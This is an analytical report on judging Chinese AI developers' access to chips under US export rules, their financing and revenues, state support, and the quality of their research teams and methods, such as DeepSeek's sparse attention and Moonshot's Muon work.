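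The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to anyone in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Companies based in the United States are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The licence requirement limits how many new chips reach the places where Chinese companies have been renting them. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to the four South-east Asian countries. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, but the limit on supplying Chinese companies applies there too.

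The rule might not last in its present form. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, and a court might find that BIS needs a new law to control remote access. WilmerHale raises this doubt because BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the assumption that it needed one. Enforcement is also a weak point, because BIS relies on data centres around the world to find out who ultimately owns their customers. Katten says that if a data centre won't provide that information, the supplier is presumed to know that the use is prohibited. This gives suppliers a strong reason to ask, but it is less effective against a customer who lies convincingly.

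Until BIS rules on the first applications, it makes sense to estimate each company's computing power both with and without its rented chips, and to say which estimate is more likely to be right.

### What Huawei can supply

Chips made in China are the only ones that American rules can't cut off directly, and Huawei's Ascend line is the most important. Huawei plans for its Ascend 950 chips to reach a peak speed of 2 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia claims 35 quadrillion for training on Rubin, its 2026 generation, or about 17 times as much. The gap in memory speed is smaller: Rubin can read 22 terabytes a second, and the faster version of the 950 can read 4. These are the manufacturers' own maximums, and real training runs get much less out of either chip.

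Rubin is the right comparison for judging whether Chinese companies can keep up with their American rivals, who will be training on it. But Chinese companies can't buy Rubin, so the comparison is misleading for judging whether they will want Huawei's chips. Huawei's older Ascend 910C has about 80% of an H100's arithmetic speed and is roughly five times as fast as an H20.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 910C chips and has about 1.7 times the peak speed of a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, but it draws about four times as much power. Electricity is plentiful in China, so the larger problem is that each system needs so many chips, and Huawei can't make enough of them.

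SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Only the Dutch company ASML produces them, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC uses older machines, which need more steps to make the same chip and produce more defective ones. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. If Huawei made that many and they all worked as specified, China as a whole would gain about 480,000 H100-equivalents.

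Memory may be the tighter limit. AI chips need a special, very fast kind, and the United States has banned its sale to China since December 2024. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 used Chinese-made memory. The others relied on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes. If the stockpiles ran out and nothing replaced them, Huawei could make only about a sixth as many chips at full quality, however many processors SMIC made. An estimate of Huawei's future output therefore has to include a forecast of Chinese memory production, because an estimate based on SMIC's production alone will be too high.

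Software limits how much of a chip's computing power a company can use. Most AI code relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and engineers have to rewrite and retune it for Huawei's Ascend chips. A large training run also needs thousands of chips to work together for months, and a fault in one can stop the rest. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, failed to complete the run and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. The newspaper said DeepSeek was still using Ascend chips to serve users.

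Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and Huawei's openPangu are now some evidence that full training runs on Chinese chips are possible. Meituan says it used 50,000 chips, but we can't tell from that number how efficiently it used them. If each chip did 30% as much work as an H100, 50,000 of them would do about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is enough to train a model with about 280 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each have fewer than 40 billion active parameters. Unless LongCat-2.0 has far more than those models, the run must have been short, the chips must have been slow, or many of them must have been idle for much of the time.

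To settle this, an assessor would need to know how long the run lasted and how often it was interrupted, as well as how many chips it used. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long runs at close to Western performance. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with American models to widen at first, and China's industry to become less vulnerable to supply cutoffs later. Both forecasts are plausible, and both depend on Huawei making enough chips.

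### Where the sixteenfold American lead comes from

80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's but doesn't explain the calculation. It also reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours export controls, that distillation closes about half the gap in capability and is worth as much as having four times as many chips. If every fourfold increase in computing power raises capability by the same amount, one such increase closes half of a sixteenfold gap, because 4 × 4 = 16. The two figures match closely, so they probably come from the same calculation.

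The claim that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China seems to be independent support, but it may not be. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027, which leaves a third from Chinese ones. If the United States has 16 times as much as all of that, it has 48 times as much as the Chinese-made third. The figure of 50 could therefore be nearly the same claim in another form. ("Makes" is also loose, since factories in Taiwan produce most of Nvidia's chips.)

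A count of data centres gave a smaller American lead. When Epoch AI surveyed large AI computing clusters in early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power it found and China had about 15%, a ratio of five. The survey covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies had good reason not to disclose their clusters. American companies have also added a lot of computing power since then. These differences could explain a rise from five to 16, but they could also mean that one of the figures is wrong.

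Each country's total also depends on whether chips are counted by owner, location or user. H100s in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents could count as American, Malaysian or Chinese. Counting by location would leave the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad out of China's total, which makes the American lead look larger than it is for the companies doing the training. The November rule could greatly change the total by user even if no chips move.

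Sixteen to one is therefore a rough estimate, and five to one and 30 to one are both possible. It also compares countries, and American computing power is divided among many large companies and a huge number of users, so the ratio between Anthropic, for example, and the best-supplied Chinese developer may be quite different.

### Whether efficiency makes up for it

If Chinese companies have a sixteenth of the computing power but trail by only six and a half months, they don't necessarily use it much better, because part of the gap closes without any special skill.

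The first reason is that they are matching an older model, which an American company trained when it had fewer chips. Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. At 4.5 times a year, it grows by a factor of about 2.3 in six and a half months. The second reason is that methods improve everywhere. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 1.8 in six and a half months. Multiplied together, the two account for a factor of about four.

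The Institute for Progress attributes the remaining factor of four to distillation. But if it calculated that factor as a remainder, the figure also includes everything else that helps, such as better methods that only the Chinese companies have and Lambert's explanations for Z.ai's results, such as faster release and narrower models. If better methods accounted for the whole factor, Chinese developers would be getting four times as much out of each operation as American ones. Their true advantage is probably well below that, given the evidence of large-scale distillation.

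If nothing else helps the follower, the same growth rates give a lag of about 13 months. Together they multiply to 13.5-fold growth a year (4.5 times 3), so a sixteenfold increase takes 12.8 months. This is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese developers with nobody to learn from, but it is sensitive to the inputs. A fivefold lead would give a lag of about seven months, leaving almost nothing to attribute to distillation or efficiency.

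DeepSeek-V3 is evidence that Chinese researchers can do a lot with few chips. But DeepSeek published its methods, so a leading company with 16 times as many chips can use them too. A secret method would help more, but Chinese developers have mostly published theirs. Finding new methods also takes experiments, which need chips. An efficient company can stay close behind the leaders on a small budget, but to overtake them it would need an efficiency advantage roughly as large as their advantage in computing power, and it would have to maintain it.

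At these growth rates, halving China's computing power would add a little over three months to the lag, so losing some rented chips would hurt the country as a whole but not decisively. The loss can be much worse for a single company, because one that rents nearly all its chips could lose most of them at once.

### An estimate for one company

Suppose a company has 60,000 H20s in China, 10,000 rented H100s in Malaysia and 20,000 Ascend 910Cs. The H20s are equivalent to 9,000 H100s, and the rented chips add another 10,000. The Ascends are equivalent to 16,000 H100s by their specifications, but perhaps half that if software problems and faults waste much of their time. The total is equivalent to between 27,000 and 35,000 H100s.

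The company can't use that total for one training run, because the chips are of different kinds and in different countries. Its best choice for the run is probably the rented H100s, which could do about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, half as many as it took to train GPT-5. The company would use the H20s to serve users and the Ascends to run experiments.

If the Malaysian operator fails to get a licence, the company loses about a third of its computing power, including all of its best chips for training. It would then have to move its main run to the Ascends. They could do between 2.7 and 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations in the same time, so by this estimate the company would lose little or no training capacity. But its engineers would need months to adapt their code, the experiments would have to move to the much slower H20s or stop, and the first long run might fail. The company's next model would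 depend on a kind of run it has never completed. This matters more than the lost third of its computing power, but an assessor who recorded only the total would miss it.

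## Judging whether a company can pay for frontier training

A company that can get chips still has to pay for them. It can use profits from another business, money from investors, or revenue from its models. Most Chinese developers combine at least two of these, and the evidence for each is in different documents.

### Where to look for the money

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu rely on profits from businesses such as shopping, entertainment and advertising. Free cash flow, the cash their operations bring in minus capital expenditure, is the figure to look for in their annual and quarterly reports. *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, reports that the three companies' combined free cash flow fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

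A large company with a negative figure can still spend by borrowing. In 2025 Tencent typically paid 2.8% on long-term yuan loans, while the five big American cloud companies paid about 4.4% on long-term bonds, according to 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026). ByteDance doesn't publish full accounts, so an assessor has to rely on press reports, such as a report that about 30 banks lent it $29.6 billion in September.

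Start-ups have few assets to offer a bank as security, so they raise money by selling shares. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax together raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The amount raised in a funding round matters more than the valuation. Moonshot's valuation rose from $4 billion to $50 billion in about eight months, but the company received only what investors paid for new shares.

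Funding can also become scarce quickly. Stan (2026) notes in *China's AI financing gap* that China's STAR 50 index of technology shares fell 43% between late July and late November. Some of the start-ups' investors are the large companies, so a shortage of money at those companies may also reduce funding for the start-ups. WireScreen (2026), which traces company ownership, found that Tencent had invested in all five of the start-ups it examined and that Alibaba was MiniMax's largest outside shareholder.

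The best document on a start-up is the prospectus it publishes before listing in Hong Kong. It breaks down revenue by product and gives the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's gross margin was 4.7% on its consumer apps and 69.4% on its services for developers and businesses, according to 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Only about 6% of the apps' users paid.

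A prospectus goes out of date quickly, so the assessor should also read the latest interim results. Z.ai's prospectus showed 85% of revenue coming from systems installed on customers' own premises, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). By the first half of 2026, that share had fallen to 13.5%.

### Separating AI spending from capital expenditure

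Capital expenditure includes warehouses and offices as well as data centres, so the total overstates AI spending. Alibaba's investment rose to 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, and BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, attributes the increase largely to cloud computing. When a report gives no breakdown, the increase since before the AI boom is a rough estimate of AI spending.

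Total capital expenditure can also leave out AI spending. In the second quarter of 2026, Tencent reported 59 billion yuan of capital expenditure and made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, which it counted under operating cash flow. Looking only at capital expenditure would miss nearly half of the combined amount. Capital expenditure also usually excludes chip rent, which is a running cost. Start-ups that rent most of their chips may therefore have almost no capital expenditure, so their research spending is a better guide.

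A large company spends only part of its AI budget on training its own models. Alibaba and Tencent also buy chips to rent to cloud customers, including other developers. If a start-up rents chips from Alibaba, adding the start-up's rent to Alibaba's chip spending would count the same computing power twice.

### What MiniMax's loss would buy

MiniMax had $79 million in revenue in 2025 and an adjusted loss of $250 million, according to *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (Gordon, 2026). Its adjusted costs were therefore about $329 million, and investors had to cover the $250 million loss.

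The adjusted loss is a better guide than the reported loss to how fast a company uses up money. Caixin gives a loss of about 3.6 billion yuan (roughly $500 million) for the first three quarters alone, but part of the difference between that and the adjusted figure probably involves no spending. Early investors in a start-up can often demand their money back if it doesn't list by a certain date, and accountants treat that right as a debt until the listing. As the start-up becomes more valuable, the debt grows and so does the reported loss. Nuefunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You* describes such an arrangement at Z.ai.

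To convert the loss into chip time, an assessor needs a rental price. A low one is $2 an hour, the price used in DeepSeek-V3's training cost. A high one can be estimated from current chip prices in China, where sellers on a second-hand site ask nearly $3 million for an Nvidia DGX B300 server, about eight times the American price, according to 聯合新聞網's *屋漏偏逢連夜雨 紐時：大陸發展AI雄心正遭遇資金困境*. The server has eight chips, so each costs about $375,000, or $10.70 an hour over four years of constant use. If each chip does the work of 2.3 H100s, as the similar B200 does, that is about $4.65 per H100-hour, or roughly $5 with electricity.

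| | At $2 an hour | At $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time for which $250 million would rent 10,000 H100s | 17 months | 7 months |
| Time for which it would rent 100,000 H100s | 7 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Cost of a 100-day run on 10,000 H100s | $48 million | $120 million |
| Cost of a 100-day run on 100,000 H100s | $480 million | $1.2 billion |

At 40% utilisation, the smaller run is about half the size of GPT-5's training, and an amount equal to MiniMax's loss would pay for two to five such runs. The larger run is about five times the size of GPT-5's training, and the same amount would pay for a fifth to a half of that run.

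These estimates cover only the final run. If experiments and post-training took four times as much computing as the final run, the larger project would cost between $2.4 billion and $6 billion. That is 10 to 24 times MiniMax's 2025 loss, and MiniMax also had to pay for staff and marketing.

MiniMax's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had since grown to about $800 million by August 2026. But its gross margin fell to 18% in the first half of the year, which would leave about $144 million a year after the cost of sales. Even spending all of that on chips at the low price would cover less than a third of the larger final run, so MiniMax would have to keep raising money from investors.

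### American and Chinese totals

| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure in 2026, Moody's forecast | Over $785 billion (six companies) | About $140 billion (leading technology companies) | 5.6 |
| AI data-centre investment in 2026, Rhodium Group's estimate | About $800 billion | $139 billion | 5.8 |
| Annualised AI revenue in September 2026, Epoch AI's estimate | $105 billion (two companies) | $11 billion (six companies) | 9.5 |

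The Moody's figures come from Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, and the Epoch AI figures come from EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). Rhodium's Chinese total includes Huawei and the state telecoms companies, which train few of the leading models.

The total for Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu alone is smaller. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan (about $31 billion) in the first half of 2026. If they spend as much again in the second half and ByteDance spends the $23 billion it was planning late last year, the four will spend about $85 billion. The true figure is probably higher, because ByteDance has since raised its plan. Alphabet and Meta spent $169 billion in 2025, and both planned to spend more this year.

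A dollar buys different amounts of computing in the two countries. Land and construction are cheaper in China, according to Moody's analysis in Caixin (2026), but restricted chips cost far more. The six American companies also have about $1.2 trillion in leases, some of which haven't started yet. From 2022 to June 2026, American companies acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies about 2.6 million, according to Epoch AI. That ratio of nearly eight is similar to the spending gap.

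The revenue figures are less exact than the ratio suggests. ByteDance's $4 billion and Alibaba's $2.4 billion come mainly from selling access to models through their clouds, and estimates for DeepSeek range from $500 million to $1 billion. But even if the Chinese total were doubled, it would be only about a fifth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

Neither country's model sales come close to paying for its data centres. Rhodium Group calculates that Chinese AI revenue covers less than 8% of this year's investment. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue covers about 13% of all American investment. The Americans' larger advantage is that outside investors will fund the gap. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion when it listed in November, about three times what the four Chinese start-ups raised in the first eight months of the year.

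### Why popular models earn so little

Chinese developers charge much less than Anthropic. 虎嗅网, citing Artificial Analysis's estimates, reports that a standard task costs between 4 and 50 cents on most leading Chinese models, even after this year's price rises, and between $2 and $4 on the top Claude models. Consumers in China are also used to free apps. ByteDance's Doubao assistant has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions.

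Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to raise prices, because any company with enough chips can download the model and sell access to it. According to 张, twelve competitors were offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter within a day of its release on 26 August. By 15 September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic there fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Total use of the model grew by 17%, but Z.ai's sales volume fell by 70%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

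Developers are trying to recover some of this money. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires cloud businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to negotiate a separate agreement, and Moonshot is seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from the model. It may not be able to enforce the licence, because the law on who owns the copyright in model weights is unsettled.

Low prices win users, who may become paying customers. Chinese models process 46.4% of the tokens on OpenRouter and American ones 35.7%, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026). Z.ai's annualised revenue grew about twentyfold between January and August. American revenue could also be vulnerable, since spending data suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic get 80% of their business revenue from 1% of customers, who have the most to gain from switching.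 Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, thinks the greater danger for America is that Chinese models win because they are good enough and much cheaper.

This argument works best for companies with something else to sell. Alibaba can give away a model and charge for the cloud it runs on. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 22% in the second quarter, which the company attributes partly to AI. The revenue totals above don't include that money. A start-up without another business earns nothing from a customer who runs its model on their own chips. Anthropic has 14.8% of OpenRouter's traffic but receives more than half of the money spent there. Until a start-up's gross profit rises with its usage, popularity is weak evidence that it can pay for a larger training run. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the Chinese industry could remain unprofitable until 2030, The Business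 Times reports.

### What the state pays for

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published a report with an annex on state support for Chinese AI developers. In the foreword, the committees' chairmen claim that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the leading developers sustain heavy losses. The chairmen advocate tougher policy, and they announced the report under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

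Rhodium's data support only part of their claim. According to 鞭牛士Bianews, state funds and related bodies provided about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. In chips and servers, government funds and mostly state-owned banks provided over 60%, but 虎嗅网 reports that models and applications have relied mainly on private money. Both outlets repeat Rhodium's figures, so neither is independent confirmation. WireScreen's ownership research is consistent with those figures, since the outside shareholders it highlights are Tencent and Alibaba.

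Local governments subsidise computing in several ways, including vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for rented chips. Asia Financial, citing the Financial Times, reports that subsidies in one city may have covered up to 30% of the cost of buying AI chips. The subsidies also attracted contractors who mainly wanted the money, and in July 2025 only about 30% of China's AI computing capacity was in use. Subsidies for unused chips don't help a developer, and a voucher is useful for a frontier training run only if the data centre has thousands of good chips linked together.

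The central government's plans are also smaller than they sound. In June the press reported a plan to invest 2 trillion yuan in data centres over five years, or about $60 billion a year. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, notes that officials had announced the same figure 18 months earlier as the total investment they expected, some of which could be private.

Cheap electricity saves Chinese companies little. An H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, which would cost 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Industrial electricity in China is 30% to 60% cheaper than in developed countries, so the saving is 4 to 8 cents an hour on a chip that rents for at least $2 an hour. Huawei's large systems use more than twice as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's, which cancels out most of that saving. China's spare power is a more useful advantage, because new data centres don't have to wait for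 electricity.

Easier stock market listings may help start-ups more than any of these subsidies. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January, which let them sell shares to the public despite heavy losses. Allowing companies to list costs the government little, but investors can still refuse to buy the shares.

The state could do much more. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* notes that Beijing used state capital to build up its solar and electric-car industries. Rhodium expects even a larger programme to favour chips over frontier developers. That seems likely, because a bank can lend against a factory but not a research team. A forecast should still allow for a direct rescue of one or two developers, since Beijing could decide on it quickly.

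### When more money would not help

Logan Wright, co-author of the Rhodium report, told The New York Times that financing constraints would probably matter more than chip shortages in the long run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models," but also that DeepSeek's models are as large as its chips allow. Both can be true, because a chip shortage raises prices. If the only available servers cost eight times the American price, the same budget buys an eighth as many.

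More money doesn't help a company get chips that nobody may sell or rent to it. A Chinese company can still rent about 750 H100s at one site abroad without a licence, which costs about $13 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. Raising another billion dollars wouldn't let it rent a large cluster there. The money would help only if the company could buy Chinese chips or already had more Nvidia chips available in China. Moonshot could be in this position if regulators refuse licences to its suppliers.

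To find out whether a company is limited by money or by chips, an assessor should ask what it would do with twice its budget. Tencent was profitable in 2025, but its capital expenditure gradually fell because it had trouble getting AI chips, so more money would have changed little. A company that can get chips but cuts its spending plans, or sells shares at a lower price than before, is probably short of money.

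Any judgment about whether a company can pay for frontier training needs a date, because the answer can change within months. Nvidia began shipping H200s to China in August, so for a time a company's budget mattered more. In November, Nvidia said it would stop exporting chips to China.

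## Judging a company's researchers and research

Two companies with the same chips and budget can build very different models, and much of the difference comes from their researchers. Researchers choose which experiments to run, and most new ideas fail. A company that can run only a sixteenth as many experiments as its rival needs a success rate sixteen times as high to find as many improvements.

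Researchers also have to make large training runs work. A method that helps a small model can fail on a big one, and a model's errors can jump partway through a run, which may force engineers to go back to an earlier saved copy. DeepSeek says it never had to do this while training DeepSeek-V3. If true, this is good evidence that its team is capable.

Outsiders can't measure this skill directly, but they can look at where a company's authors trained and worked, how many researchers stay, whether rivals adopt its methods, and who joins or leaves.

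### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

The first of these measures follows a study for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched OpenAlex, a free database of research publications, for the 223 names on DeepSeek's first five research papers. OpenAlex listed the institutions under which 201 of these researchers had published.

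Of those 201, 111 (55%) had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Another 49, about a quarter, had belonged to an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. DeepSeek's authors already had a research record, with a median of 249 citations, compared with 338 for the authors credited on OpenAI's o1 model.

The Hoover Institution updated the study in June 2026, adding the papers on DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4. The number of authors grew to 356, and the share who had worked or studied only in China was almost unchanged, at 53.5% of those with known institutions.

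These figures are less reliable than they look, partly because many Chinese researchers share a name and OpenAlex sometimes merges different people into one record. The 2025 study's list of American institutions includes the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, a cancer centre and Boston Children's Hospital, which are unlikely affiliations for DeepSeek's staff. A wrongly merged record can make someone who never left China appear to have worked abroad, so the true share trained only in China may be higher than 55%. It also adds the other person's citations, which could partly explain why the authors with American ties appear to be the most cited.

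Other errors push the share the other way. OpenAlex misses a stay abroad that produced no publication, such as an internship. It also counts an affiliation whether it came from a degree, a job or a short visit. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek R1 had a foreign degree, while Zegart and Johnston link several of them to American or British institutions. Both accounts can be right if those links were visits. But Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* exaggerates when it describes China's frontier AI as the work of people who never left the country.

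Not all authors are researchers, either. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 197 people, of whom 30 worked on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance. Where a paper lists roles, an assessor comparing the sizes of research teams should leave such people out.

The study's largest limitation is that it started with people who had ended up at DeepSeek. Chinese researchers who stayed in America don't work for Chinese companies, so almost any sample of a Chinese company's staff would show that most of those who had been to America came back. The sample therefore gives little support to Zegart and Johnston's conclusion that the United States trains Chinese researchers and then loses them.

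### How many researchers stay

To find out how many Chinese AI researchers leave America, one has to start with those working or studying there. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) did this in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They started with a sample of 675 authors whose papers NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted in 2019. Exactly 100 of them had taken their first degree in China and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

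So the United States kept most of the people the Hoover study could not cover. But one of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot. Another founded a start-up, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors. A retention rate counts Yang as one person in a hundred, which is a poor measure of his effect on the competition.

The flow of new researchers is changing faster. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026) repeats the conference count for about 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025. The Economist separately sampled 600 papers from the same conference.

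| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022, earlier edition of Carnegie's count | 2025, Carnegie | 2025, The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% | About half |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 57% | 69% | 68% |

The two counts differ by several percentage points on some rows, but both show that China has overtaken the United States in the number of authors working there. China did this almost entirely with its own graduates. If 57% of authors have a Chinese first degree and 69% of those work in China, they account for about 39 percentage points of the 41% of authors who work in China. The United States still attracts far more people from abroad, with 30 Chinese-origin researchers working there for every American-origin researcher working in China.

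People who publish conference papers are an imperfect sample of those who build frontier models. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while many of America's best researchers work at companies that publish little. The count leaves out researchers who don't publish, so it probably exaggerates China's lead. Rankings of institutions are even less reliable. Carnegie puts Peking University first, but AI World's count of the same conference put Tsinghua University first and Peking University third, according to KrASIA.

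The figures are also slow to reflect policy changes. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* notes that many of these authors chose where to study or work before the latest American visa restrictions and research cuts. Those policies could raise the Chinese share in the next count.

For an individual company, these national figures mainly show how easily it can replace its researchers. A Chinese developer can recruit from the world's largest supply of new AI researchers, but it gets little help from foreigners.

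### Methods that rivals adopt

A method that competitors use in their own training runs is better evidence of a company's research ability than its paper count, because competitors risk wasting their own computing time if the method fails. Published measurements exist for three such methods from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

The first is the design of DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. The model has 236 billion parameters but uses 21 billion for any one token. It also uses latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about earlier text. DeepSeek reported that the model performed better than its earlier 67-billion-parameter model, cost 42.5% less to train, and needed 93.3% less memory for that stored data. These gains are relative to DeepSeek's own older model,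 so they don't show an advantage over American designs. DeepSeek didn't invent mixture-of-experts, but it did introduce latent attention, which Moonshot later used in Kimi K2.

DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the computation needed to process long texts. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length, L. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small component called an indexer, which uses little computation to score all the earlier tokens. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 most relevant, so its work grows with L × 2,048 instead of L². For a text of 128,000 tokens, the main attention makes about 3% as many comparisons as ordinary attention would.

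The real saving is smaller because the indexer still has to process every pair of tokens. *IndexCache* (2026) describes the indexer as needing an order of magnitude less compute than the main attention. If it needs a tenth as much as full attention, the total compute for attention falls to about 13% of its previous level, while the rest of the model needs as much as before. DeepSeek shows the saving in money only in a chart. It found no substantial loss of quality, but adapting the existing model took about 946 billion tokens of further training, about 6% of the number used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Z.ai used the method in GLM-5, and Meituan's team cites DeepSeek's work in its own version, *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026).

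Moonshot's contribution was to the optimiser, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each round of training. The standard optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each parameter largely on its own. Another, Muon, treats a layer's parameters as a single grid and evens out the adjustment across it, so that a few strong patterns don't dominate. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) credits Jordan and colleagues with introducing Muon in 2024. Moonshot's researchers worked out how to use it on large models, by limiting how big the parameters can grow and rescaling the adjustments, as *MuonAll* (2025) explains. They found that Muon needed about half as much computing as AdamW to reach the same result.

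Another group's test, *Muon* (2025), got almost the same figure, between 48% and 52%. But *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found in October that although Muon always won when both optimisers saw the same data, AdamW took less time to train language models. In the version of Muon it tested, the optimiser itself took up more than half the training time. That overhead should matter less in a large run, where each adjustment to the model is based on much more text, but the saving depends on good engineering. Two of Moonshot's rivals evidently think the saving is worth having, since according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Z.ai used Muon to pretrain GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it for V4.

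This measure misses secret methods, so it favours companies that publish. An American developer could have something better than Muon without anyone outside knowing. Once rivals have adopted a method, it no longer gives its inventor an advantage, but it is still evidence that the team may find another.

### Whether scarcity has made Chinese teams more efficient

Many people think a shortage of chips forced Chinese researchers to become more efficient than American ones. DeepSeek's two designs are consistent with this, since each saves memory or chip time. Nathan Lambert's praise for Z.ai's efficiency, published in Interconnects, is too.

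The measured savings don't establish it, though. DeepSeek-V2's design cut training costs by a factor of about 1.7, and Muon cut them by a factor of about two. Together they would cut costs by a factor of about 3.5 if the savings multiply, which nobody has shown. Epoch AI estimates that the whole field improves threefold a year, which would produce the same gain in 14 months. The methods show that Chinese researchers contribute to ordinary progress.

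Differences within each country are also at least as large as the supposed difference between the two countries. Alibaba used far more training compute for Qwen3-Max than Moonshot did for Kimi K2 Thinking, with almost the same result, and the contrast between Grok 4 and GPT-5 is even greater. The Chinese pair fits the theory, since Alibaba has more chips than Moonshot, but it also fits the simpler explanation that some teams are just better. Selection also makes the surviving companies look efficient, because those that had few chips and used them badly, or ran out of money, have stopped training large models.

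DeepSeek itself describes the shortage as a handicap. In its V3.2 paper of December 2025, it wrote that the gap between open and closed models seemed to be widening, and listed too little computing for post-training as one of three causes. The shortage has more plausibly changed what Chinese teams work on than how good they are. They have had a strong reason to make models cheaper to run, and less chance to learn what happens at the largest scale.

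### What can weaken a research team

Departures are hard to judge from headcounts because a few people may do the most important work. DeepSeek's R1 paper lists 194 authors, 18 of them as core contributors. If five of those 18 left, DeepSeek would lose less than 3% of the paper's authors but more than a quarter of the core group.

Comparing the names on successive papers gives a rough record of who is still active, although a paper can credit people who have already left. In the Hoover update, 31 people appear on all seven papers, the same number that appeared on all five of the original papers. If both counts used the same definition, they must be the same 31 people, which would be reassuring. But the update also gives a different figure for the group's earlier citations, so the counts may not be comparable. Press reports, by contrast, leave out people who matter, because they cover famous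 people and ignore the engineer who knows why the last training run failed.

Higher pay has made it easier to keep people in China. Ma told an interviewer that salaries there are now fairly close to those in Silicon Valley, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Higher pay helps China more than it helps any one start-up, because a start-up has to match offers from ByteDance and Tencent as well as from America. American companies still recruit Chinese researchers. According to a leaked list cited by The Economist, half the staff of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China.

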